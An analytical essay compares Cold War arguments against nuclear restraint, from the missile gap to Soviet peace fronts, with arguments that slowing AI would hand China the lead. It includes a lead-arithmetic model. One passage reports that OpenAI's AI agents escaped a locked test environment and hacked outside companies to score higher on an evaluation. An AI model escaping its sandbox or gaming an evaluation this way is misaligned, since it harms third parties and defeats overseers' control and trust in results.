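# "The other side will win": the Soviet threat, the China race and the case against nuclear and AI restraint

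## The argument and the two movements it was used against

The adversary argument is the claim that a country should refuse to restrain a dangerous technology because a hostile rival would gain from the restraint. American and British governments used it against the campaigns against nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union as the rival. Opponents of slowing down artificial intelligence (AI) now make the same argument about China. Its strength depends partly on whether campaigners want unilateral restraint, in which one side stops or slows without waiting for the other, or mutual restraint, in which each side does so on condition that the other does too. An argument that is very strong against unilateral restraint may need much more support to work against mutual restraint.

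### The campaigns against nuclear weapons

Opposition to the bomb became a mass movement in the late 1950s, when hydrogen-bomb tests were scattering radioactive fallout across the world and scientists were finding traces of it in milk. In the United States, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), formed in 1957, campaigned mainly for an end to testing. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), launched in Britain early in 1958, wanted Britain to give up its own bombs whatever the Soviet Union did. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Testing continued underground and the arsenals kept growing, but most of the protesters stopped campaigning.

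The movement returned around 1980, much larger than before. US-Soviet relations had worsened. The Soviet Union was replacing older missiles aimed at Western Europe with the more accurate SS-20, and NATO planned to respond by deploying American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Europe. In the United States, this led to the Freeze, a campaign for a US-Soviet halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, American peace groups were already promoting a halt by the United States alone when Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged them in December 1979 to call for a bilateral one, which she thought most Americans would support.

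She judged the politics well. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. That autumn, nine of the ten states that held referendums on the Freeze backed it. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a Freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but the Republican Senate blocked it. Abroad, where many groups favoured unilateral steps, an estimated five million people joined anti-nuclear demonstrations in the autumn of 1983, but NATO still began to deploy its missiles that November. President Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the Freeze throughout, won re-election by a landslide in 1984, and the campaign lost momentum.

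### The campaigns to slow AI

Some vocabulary is necessary here. Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Nobody writes the behaviour of such a model line by line. Its makers train it on vast amounts of data, and the training consumes enormous quantities of compute, which is the trade's word for computing power, supplied mostly by specialised chips in data centres. Companies need compute a second time to run the finished model for their customers. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and several of the leading companies are openly pursuing it. (Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, which has done nothing for clarity.)

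The movement to restrain AI is young, and many of its most prominent advocates build it or used to. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. A pause stops the development of more capable AI for a time, while a slowdown only reduces its pace. The laboratories neither paused nor slowed down. PauseAI, a protest group founded in the Netherlands that spring, took up the demand and has pressed for an international treaty. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, and nobody could have used the extra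 time.

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, were among the first 850 or so public figures to sign, according to Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*. Prince Harry, the billionaire Richard Branson and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon also signed, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported over 50,000 signatories.

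Then the companies' own staff joined in. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on an evaluation. The episode rattled even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. It did not ask anybody to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By early August Willison (2026) had counted 1,324 signatures.

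Events moved even faster in September. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) begins the story on the 8th, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. On the 12th Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace, and by evening Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. President Trump replied the next day. According to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), he was worried about ceding America's edge over China, blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he did not identify, and said that "whoever wins with AI wins."

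### The five premises

That is a slogan, and the argument behind it is better than the slogan. In its strongest form it has five premises:

1. The rival is racing, and would pull ahead if we slowed.
2. The rival would cheat on any agreement.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than the danger we fear from the technology.
4. Only our own government feels public pressure.
5. No acceptable deal is on offer.

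The argument compares two risks. Restraint lowers the chance of a disaster from the technology but raises the chance that the rival wins, and the argument succeeds if restraint adds more harm than it avoids. Premise 1 states that the rival's chances would rise, and premise 3 states how much that matters. If both are true, unilateral restraint is hard to defend. But a supporter of mutual restraint can accept both, because a mutual halt is meant to keep either side from pulling ahead. The argument works against a mutual halt only if it also shows that the rival would cheat or would never agree to acceptable terms.

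Premise 4 concerns campaigning more than policy. A movement may sincerely ask both governments to stop, but if only one has to worry about voters and marchers, only that one will feel the pressure, and a demand for mutual restraint may produce unilateral restraint.

Premise 1 also implies that the danger continues if the rival carries on, which slogans about winning tend to leave out. Soviet warheads could have destroyed American cities however few the United States kept, and an AI that escaped human control in Shanghai would be unlikely to stay there. On this view, restraint at home loses the race and makes the country very little safer.

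Reagan set out nearly the whole case in two speeches. He told the UN General Assembly in June 1982 that the Soviet Union had raised its defence spending by 40 per cent over a decade in which American spending fell, and that it had forged ahead while the United States held back. He accused Moscow of breaking agreements on chemical and biological weapons, and added that closed societies hide their true military spending even from their own people. He also said that police in Moscow were arresting demonstrators and snatching their buttons while the Soviet government tried to exploit the peace movement in the West, which is the classic form of premise 4.

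In the other speech, to a convention of evangelicals in Florida in March 1983, Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech reproduces a story he told with approval, about a father who would rather see his little girls die believing in God than grow up under communism and lose their faith. This is premise 3 in a very strong form. On premise 5, Reagan's position was subtler than his reputation suggests. He did not rule out a deal with Moscow, and he had proposed deep cuts in Geneva. He objected that a freeze would reward the Soviet build-up and remove Moscow's reason to negotiate seriously. He thought the United States had to rearm before it could get an acceptable deal.

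The most careful version of the argument as applied to AI comes from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". The technology was too valuable, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop without a means of enforcement. Eight months later, he called for a slowdown himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, but he still rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the same argument against the modest slowdown Amodei does support.

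Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, gives the fullest statement of premise 3. It mainly argues that dictatorships have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which has limited their reach, and that powerful AI may remove this dependence. It also raises a military concern that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's own Mythos Preview, the Chinese state could have used it to penetrate American infrastructure. Anthropic competes with Chinese firms and wants Washington to tighten the limits on their chip supply, which is a reason to read the paper with some care but hardly a reason to think it wrong. The paper argues that safety talks with Beijing will go best when the United States holds a large lead, which is similar to Reagan's reasoning about talks with the Soviet Union.

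Premise 2 differs slightly for AI. There are no AI treaties for China to have broken, so the worry is mainly that nobody could tell if it broke one. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and concludes that a conditional pause would fail for lack of trust. Premise 4 seems to be the least developed of the five in the AI debate. Anthropic's paper describes the Chinese Communist Party as using AI to censor speech and repress dissidents. A reader could easily infer that no Chinese movement for a pause will trouble the party, but the paper does not make that argument.

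None of the five premises concerns campaigners' motives. Critics have also accused campaigners of serving the rival, knowingly or as dupes, and speakers often combine this accusation with the argument that restraint would help the rival, as Reagan did at the UN. The two are logically separate, since a sincere patriot may propose a policy that gives Moscow an advantage. Showing that a campaign has suspect supporters therefore doesn't establish what consequences its policy would have. In the AI case, critics have often suspected a profit motive instead of treason. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the chief executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

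### Differences between the cases

A president who wanted to stop building nuclear weapons could order it, because the state built them. Companies build frontier AI, and they are racing each other as well as China, so each can also argue that if it holds back, a domestic rival will win. Axios likens their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all held back. A government that wants restraint must first impose it on some of the richest companies in the world, but it can settle the race between domestic companies by law, whereas no legislature ever had authority over both Washington and Moscow.

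The balance between the rivals is also different. By 1980 the superpowers held more than 50,000 nuclear weapons between them, and Forsberg's proposal assumed a rough parity that a freeze would preserve. Reagan disputed the parity, but only the margins were at issue, since each side could destroy the other's country. In AI, the dispute is over how large the lead is and, on some measures, who holds it. Anthropic puts American models at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, concedes that such estimates are uncertain, and cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. Leavy replies in effect that China already leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a lead consists of, including which capabilities it covers, how large it is and how long it lasts.

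Whether the United States really leads China in AI affects which side would refuse a deal. If it does, China may well be the reluctant party, because a freeze would leave it in second place. A freeze at parity would require the same of both sides.

Nuclear weapons are also easier to count than AI capability. A treaty can set a number of warheads and missiles, and verification, or checking that each side keeps the agreement, can start from that number. AI capability has no comparable unit. As the Australian Institute of International Affairs article observes, an inspector can examine the centrifuges that enrich uranium but cannot examine a model in the same way. Chips and data centres can be counted, but they are inputs to AI and only indirectly show what it can do. AI development also has no clear finish line, and Anthropic, although it insists on staying ahead, warns that the word "race"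 wrongly suggests there is one.

Finally, nuclear weapons and AI are dangerous in different ways. Barring accidents, a warhead does nothing until somebody orders its use. Many AI researchers fear a system that acts against its makers' wishes, in which case winning the race might do the winner little good. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. The losses from restraint differ too, and this difference favours the opponents of a slowdown. Nobody would have missed the warheads that a freeze prevented, but Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a slowdown would mean that some people die before a cure arrives.

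## Would the rival pull ahead?

Between 1957 and 1983, American officials and politicians warned at least three times that the Soviet Union was gaining a decisive nuclear advantage. They were wrong about the overall balance each time, although some of the Soviet strengths they cited were real. That record is a reason to check similar claims about China carefully, but it can't show that they are false.

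### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Gaither committee, a panel of experts advising President Dwight Eisenhower, warned in November that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Intelligence analysts at the time estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 ICBMs within a few years. Journalists and Democratic senators warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

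Eisenhower was sceptical because U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding the expected missile bases. But he did not want to reveal the flights, and they had covered too little of the country to prove that the bases did not exist. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was behind and had reason to bluff. He encouraged the scare by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

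In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 American intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers, which was probably still too high. By then the United States had dozens of ICBMs, more missiles on submarines and about 600 heavy bombers. The missile gap was in America's favour. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations still went on to deploy 1,000 new Minuteman ICBMs.

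American analysts then made the opposite mistake: for much of the 1960s they underestimated how many missiles Moscow would build. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1967, at 1,054. The Soviet Union passed that number around 1970 and had about 1,600 by the middle of the decade. "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build," Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979. The Soviet buildup is probably the best nuclear evidence for premise 1. But the United States had limited only its number of missiles. It more than doubled its strategic warheads during the 1970s by fitting several to each missile, so Moscow never had a real halt to respond to.

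### Team B and the window of vulnerability

In 1976, in response to complaints that CIA analysts were underrating the Soviet threat, the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts examine the same intelligence. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The panel argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that CIA analysts had wrongly assumed those leaders shared the analysts' belief in mutual deterrence.

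The criticism had some merit, since the CIA was partly guessing at motives. But Team B's own guesses about hardware were poor. It thought that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the true number. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound, but suggested that Moscow might already have deployed one. In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown at all. Soviet factories were still adding missiles every year, but the build-up that Reagan had described to the UN a year earlier had already slowed.

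Meanwhile the debate had moved on to accuracy. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for the SS-18, a heavy ICBM that could carry up to ten warheads and had no American equivalent. With those missiles alone, it could aim two warheads at every American ICBM silo and have nearly a thousand left over. Hawks warned of a "window of vulnerability" in the 1980s, when a Soviet first strike could destroy almost all the American ICBMs and leave the president to choose between surrender and a suicidal attack on Soviet cities. Reagan said in March 1982 that Moscow had "a definite margin of superiority".

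He later asked a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to decide what to do about ICBMs. In its report of April 1983, the commission accepted that Soviet missiles could probably destroy nearly all of the 1,047 American silos, but it assessed the silos together with the bombers and submarines. If Moscow launched against silos and bomber bases at the same moment, missiles from Soviet submarines would hit the bomber bases about 15 minutes before the ICBMs reached the silos, and the United States could fire its own ICBMs in that interval. If Moscow instead timed its missiles to land together, the bombers would have enough warning to take off. American submarines at sea would survive in either case. The commission then recommended putting 100 new MX missiles in existing silos, which made little sense if the window was as dangerous as Reagan had claimed.

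Still, the heavy missiles were a real Soviet advantage, and so were the SS-20s. The SS-20 was a mobile missile with three warheads, and by 1983 Moscow had more than 300 launchers for it. NATO had no comparable land-based missile in Europe until it began deploying its own that November. Europeans within range had good reason to worry. But neither weapon allowed the Soviet Union to disarm the United States, which kept about half of its strategic warheads on submarines.

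Bauschard proposes much the same test for AI. On this view, a lead matters only if it goes beyond a higher place on a leaderboard and changes what one side can do to the other, for instance by allowing cyberattacks that the victim cannot detect or recover from.

### The race in official American language

Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes the speech as part of a wider pattern. That year Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters said America would otherwise lose the race to China. In July the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the Race*,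 which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

President Trump was blunter in posts on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI, according to Reuters' *Trump says there is a 'sick conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). He also called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX", as the Altoona Mirror reported in *Trump calls data center concerns a 'conspiracy'* (2026). If the danger is imaginary, restraint has no benefit, so even a small gain for China is enough reason to reject it.

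Anthropic takes the danger seriously and still wants a larger lead. Its paper describes two versions of 2028. In the better one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China can't match what American laboratories do in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the worse one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for this by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad. The paper also warns that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without proper safety checks, so a lead would partly serve to allow more caution. Amodei has long accepted premise 1. He told ChinaTalk that opponents of American AI legislation were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

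ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares these beliefs to religious dogma and accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence. The evidence on the size of the lead, at least, is fairly good.

### How large is the lead?

Most measurements of the gap between Chinese and American AI compare open-weight models with closed ones, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores each major open model on a common index and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models.

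The figure depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. It then grew by a day every day, although neither model had changed, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open model.

Other methods give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates a gap of about 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months on the research group Epoch AI's general index. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the open-weight gap in hacking at six to seven months. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), estimated a gap of three to nine months, depending on who had just released a model.

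Claims about the trend need more caution. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, but a gap in test scores is hard to convert into a lead in time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for the whole period, because each benchmark reflects the time it was made. Once nearly every model does well on an old test, the gap between their scores will look small however much the best models differ in ability.

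These figures leave out models that companies keep private. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so the true American lead could be longer. But Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models closed, so the lead could instead be shorter.

The figures also leave out how much AI each country can run and how it uses that AI. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. But Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that China had added more than ten times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States in 2024, and that its manufacturing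 and defence industries were more than twice as large. A country with slightly worse models could still gain more from them if it had more factories to use them in.

### Chips and copying

The American lead in compute is partly a result of policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them through export controls. Chhabra told the senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and were probably produced in about a hundred times the quantity. He called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor Washington could control.

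Chinese companies have found ways round the restrictions. Anthropic's paper notes that federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia, which the rules allow because they cover the sale of chips but not remote use. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to act against both smuggling and remote access, and to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry objected, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The objection is understandable, since Amodei was proposing that American companies agree to slow down while Washington forced their Chinese competitors to do so.

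Critics of the controls say that Chinese engineers learn to use compute more efficiently when they have less of it. Chan agrees that limited compute is one reason for China's interest in small, efficient models. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods takes many experiments, and therefore a lot of compute.

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is another way to compensate for a shortage of chips. It gives a developer some of the stronger model's abilities far more cheaply than developing them independently would. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. In July 2026 it said that Chinese rivals were using distillation to close the gap rapidly, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

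Anthropic uses the accusation to argue for tighter controls. If the accusation is true, it also weakens premise 1, because a rival that depends on copying American models will slow down when those models improve more slowly. Going faster also does not prevent copying or theft. Parrack argues that a lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by distilling models or stealing their weights, and that American laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state.

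### The lead arithmetic

Amodei's rule, as Bauschard restates it, is that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. Under this rule, how much the United States could slow down depends on how far ahead of China it is.

Suppose two countries progress equally fast at full pace, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader then halves its pace for a year while the rival continues at full pace. In that year the leader makes six months of full-pace progress and the rival makes twelve, so the rival catches up. A three-month lead would disappear in six months.

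Suppose that half of the rival's progress comes from copying, and that this half slows by the same proportion as the leader. The rival gets six months of progress from its own research but only three from copying. It advances nine months in total, so the leader is still three months ahead. If the leader also uses the year to stop the copying, the rival makes six months of progress and the lead does not shrink.

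| During the leader's year at half pace | Leader's progress | Rival's progress | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival does all its own research | 6 months | 12 months | None |
| Half the rival's progress comes from copying | 6 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| The leader also stops the copying | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and runs at a fraction p of full pace for T months. If a share c of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, the remaining lead is L − (1 − c)(1 − p)T months.

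The formula may understate how quickly the rival would catch up. A rival six months behind still has six months of American work to copy, so its copying might not slow at first. In the worst case it would draw level by the end of the year, just as if it had done all its own research. But it would then have nothing left to copy, and its pace would fall to what it could manage alone. In this example that is the same half pace as the leader's, so the rival would not pull ahead.

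Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from copying, but Parrack's figures allow a rough guess. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate the American lead should be growing steadily. Yet Raschka found gaps of 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro when their weights came out. Parrack's estimate may be wrong, but if it is right and the gap is not growing, nearly half of Chinese progress must come from something other than independent research. Possible sources include distillation, published papers and knowing what has already worked for somebody else, all of which depend on having a leader to follow.

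Parrack concludes that the United States can safely slow its research, because its real advantage is several years' worth of compute, not a few months of progress. Even if Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run far more AI in its economy and armed forces. A steadier pace might also lose less time than it seems to, since OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. The conclusion depends on the chip controls remaining effective, and on China not pooling its compute in a single project while American companies keep theirs separate.

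The arithmetic also assumes that a month of progress is worth the same whenever it happens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose proponents disagree. They argue that once AI can do most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage will compound, and even a small lead will become impossible to close. If they are right, giving up a few months at the wrong moment could be decisive, and premise 1 is at its strongest. Amodei says this self-improvement has begun across the industry, but he considers it a reason to slow down. The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built.

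### Is China running the same race?

Chan thinks China is running several races, and that the race to superintelligence is not the main one. American companies are betting enormous sums on superintelligence. Chinese companies try to keep pace with American models, but they and their government care more about making AI cheap, spreading it widely and putting it into robots, delivery services and factories. The government sets the direction but does not dictate what each laboratory does.

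Chhabra thinks the Chinese government is intent on dominance. He quotes Xi Jinping, who told the Communist Party's leadership in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". The official summary of the same meeting also stressed practical applications, so the speech supports Chan's view as well. Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Amadori and colleagues cite Alibaba's chief executive, who has called artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human tasks, his company's primary objective.

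China's laboratories would almost certainly keep improving their models for some time if the Americans slowed down, and for premise 1 that may matter more than China's ultimate goal. But a country that mainly wants useful applications has less reason to spend heavily on overtaking a leader that has slowed, particularly when it is short of chips.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win at AI. The belief assumes that a technological lead will last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that going faster makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions and calls the result of acting on them mutually assured deregulation, in which each country's rush leaves every country vulnerable. The argument that leads don't last is persuasive, but it can also be used against restraint.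 If an advantage disappears in months, it is a poor reason to abandon safety, but a country that slows down will also lose its advantage in months.

Some evidence suggests that people in China feel trapped in a race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him at his own job within a year. Liu wrote that if he slacked off, other companies would develop their models anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. This is one researcher's opinion, and the competitors he worries about are companies as much as countries. But his distrust suggests that an American campaign for a commanding lead gives some Chinese researchers a reason to work harder.

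American speeches were at most part of what started the competition. In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chan traces Chinese fears of falling behind first to the victory of AlphaGo, a Western AI program, over the human champion at the board game Go, and then to the release of ChatGPT. Beijing would have noticed these achievements whatever Washington said.

The more serious worry is what China might do if it believed it was losing. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Chinese leaders would then see the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants much as American hawks saw the window of vulnerability in 1980.

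## The charge that campaigners serve the enemy

Analysts can use missile counts and model scores to test the claim that a rival would pull ahead. The charge that campaigners serve the rival replaces the question of whether a proposal is sound with the question of whom it pleases. Honest campaigners may not like the answer, because Moscow did welcome much of what Western peace movements did, and Beijing would presumably be glad to see fewer American data centres.

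Accusers make the charge in three versions. The most serious is that campaigners are agents, working on the rival's instructions or for its money. To prove this, an accuser needs evidence of payments, orders or secret meetings, and some sign that the people involved knew whom they were dealing with. A milder version is that campaigners are dupes, sincere people whom the rival manipulates. Evidence of contact does little to prove this. The accuser has to show that without the rival's efforts the movement would have been smaller or would have asked for something else. In the mildest version, accusers accept that campaigners are sincere and independent but say that their policy would help the rival. This is the adversary argument, which requires no evidence about campaigners and depends on the five premises.

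The rival's approval also proves less than it seems to. Both Washington and Moscow wanted to avoid a nuclear war, so something that pleased Moscow could also be good for Washington. Neither government would have signed a treaty it disliked, so any workable agreement had to please the enemy. Governments also sometimes express approval for effect.

### Bulganin's letter

Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, first suggested a halt to hydrogen-bomb tests that April and made it a main theme of his campaign in October. He seemed at first to want the United States to stop alone, according to Time's *The Campaign*, but by then he was proposing a treaty that required only a mutual promise to stop. President Eisenhower insisted on inspection as well. The chief Soviet delegate at the United Nations promptly accepted Stevenson's idea.

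On 19 October the Soviet embassy delivered a letter from Premier Nikolai Bulganin, who renewed Moscow's support for a test ban and noted that "certain prominent public figures in the United States" agreed. Moscow published the letter before American officials could translate it. Eisenhower (1956), in *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U. S. S. R*, called it interference in an election and said he would have expelled an ambassador for doing the same. Stevenson said he resented the letter too, but Bulganin had already endorsed his best-known proposal.

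It isn't clear that Bulganin meant his letter to help Stevenson. The Harvard Crimson's *The Bear and the Bomb* (1956) called it an obvious election manoeuvre but criticised newspapers for assuming that its purpose was to boost Stevenson. A Soviet endorsement was a serious liability for an American candidate in 1956. If a rival's approval were enough to discredit a proposal, a rival could discredit any proposal it disliked by praising it.

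The public did not know that Eisenhower's advisers had suggested something very similar. According to declassified records described in Steiner's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election*, Robert Murphy, a senior State Department official, proposed on 31 August that the United States announce a one-year halt to its largest tests, without waiting for the Soviet Union. The secretary of state had approved a draft announcement. The halt would not have disrupted testing, because no Pacific tests were due for well over a year, and it would have embarrassed Moscow, which had just resumed testing. Eisenhower never acted on the proposal, and in October he told voters that a unilateral announcement would be "foolish". Steiner concludes that he was unwilling to champion an idea that Stevenson had raised first.

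Eisenhower won the election by 15 percentage points, so the letter is very unlikely to have decided it. But politicians remembered the episode as a warning to challengers not to look soft. Two years later the United States joined the Soviet Union in an informal test moratorium, although, as Steiner points out, American security interests had not changed.

### Senator Dodd and SANE

SANE, the main American group campaigning against nuclear tests, planned a large rally at Madison Square Garden in New York for 19 May 1960. Six days before the rally, Thomas Dodd, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, called its chief organiser, Henry Abrams, to a hearing of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee. The transcript, *Communist Infiltration in the Nuclear Test Ban Movement* (1960), concerns allegations that communists had organised the rally. Abrams refused to say whether he was a communist, citing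 his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chairman, asked him privately, also got no answer, and dismissed him.

The rally went ahead and filled the arena. Dodd then told the Senate that communists had infiltrated some of SANE's chapters and urged its leaders, whose sincerity he did not question, to remove them. SANE's board closed membership to communists. Some members of the New York chapters probably were communists. But Dodd did not show that SANE's policy came from the Communist Party, and SANE's founders had many reasons of their own to worry about fallout.

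The exclusion policy did SANE serious damage. Many of the New York chapters, which were among its strongest, refused to screen their members and left or lost their charters. The chemist Linus Pauling, the best-known scientist in the movement, resigned as a sponsor, and prominent pacifists accused the board of surrendering to a witch-hunt. But the policy preserved SANE's respectability. Cousins later carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev during the test-ban negotiations, though as a famous magazine editor he might have been given that role anyway. In May 1963 Dodd himself co-sponsored a Senate resolution in favour of banning tests in the atmosphere and the oceans.

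### What Moscow was really doing

Evidence of Soviet interference was much better by the 1980s. "Active measures" was the Soviet term for covert influence operations abroad, which included forgeries, front groups and propaganda. The World Peace Council, the largest front, claimed to speak for the world's peace movements, but Moscow funded and controlled it. In the Reader's Digest article *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, Barron (1982) pointed out that the council had never criticised a Soviet weapons programme and had endorsed the invasion of Afghanistan.

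Soviet intelligence officers also tried to influence European activists directly. In Denmark, KGB officers met secretly with the peace campaigner Arne Petersen and promised to help pay for advertisements in which well-known artists called for a nuclear-free Scandinavia. Norway expelled a suspected KGB man who had offered people money to write to newspapers against NATO's new missiles. Time's *The KGB* describes both cases, along with a West German investigation that found only circumstantial evidence.

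Barron's main example is the 1977 campaign against the neutron bomb, an American warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation while doing less damage to the surroundings. Moscow's news agency began denouncing the weapon in July, and the World Peace Council organised a week of protests in August. President Carter shelved the weapon the next year. Yet by Barron's own account, most of the demonstrators in West Germany and the Netherlands were not communists, and people who lived where NATO planned to explode such warheads had reason to object without any prompting from the KGB.

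### Reagan's accusation

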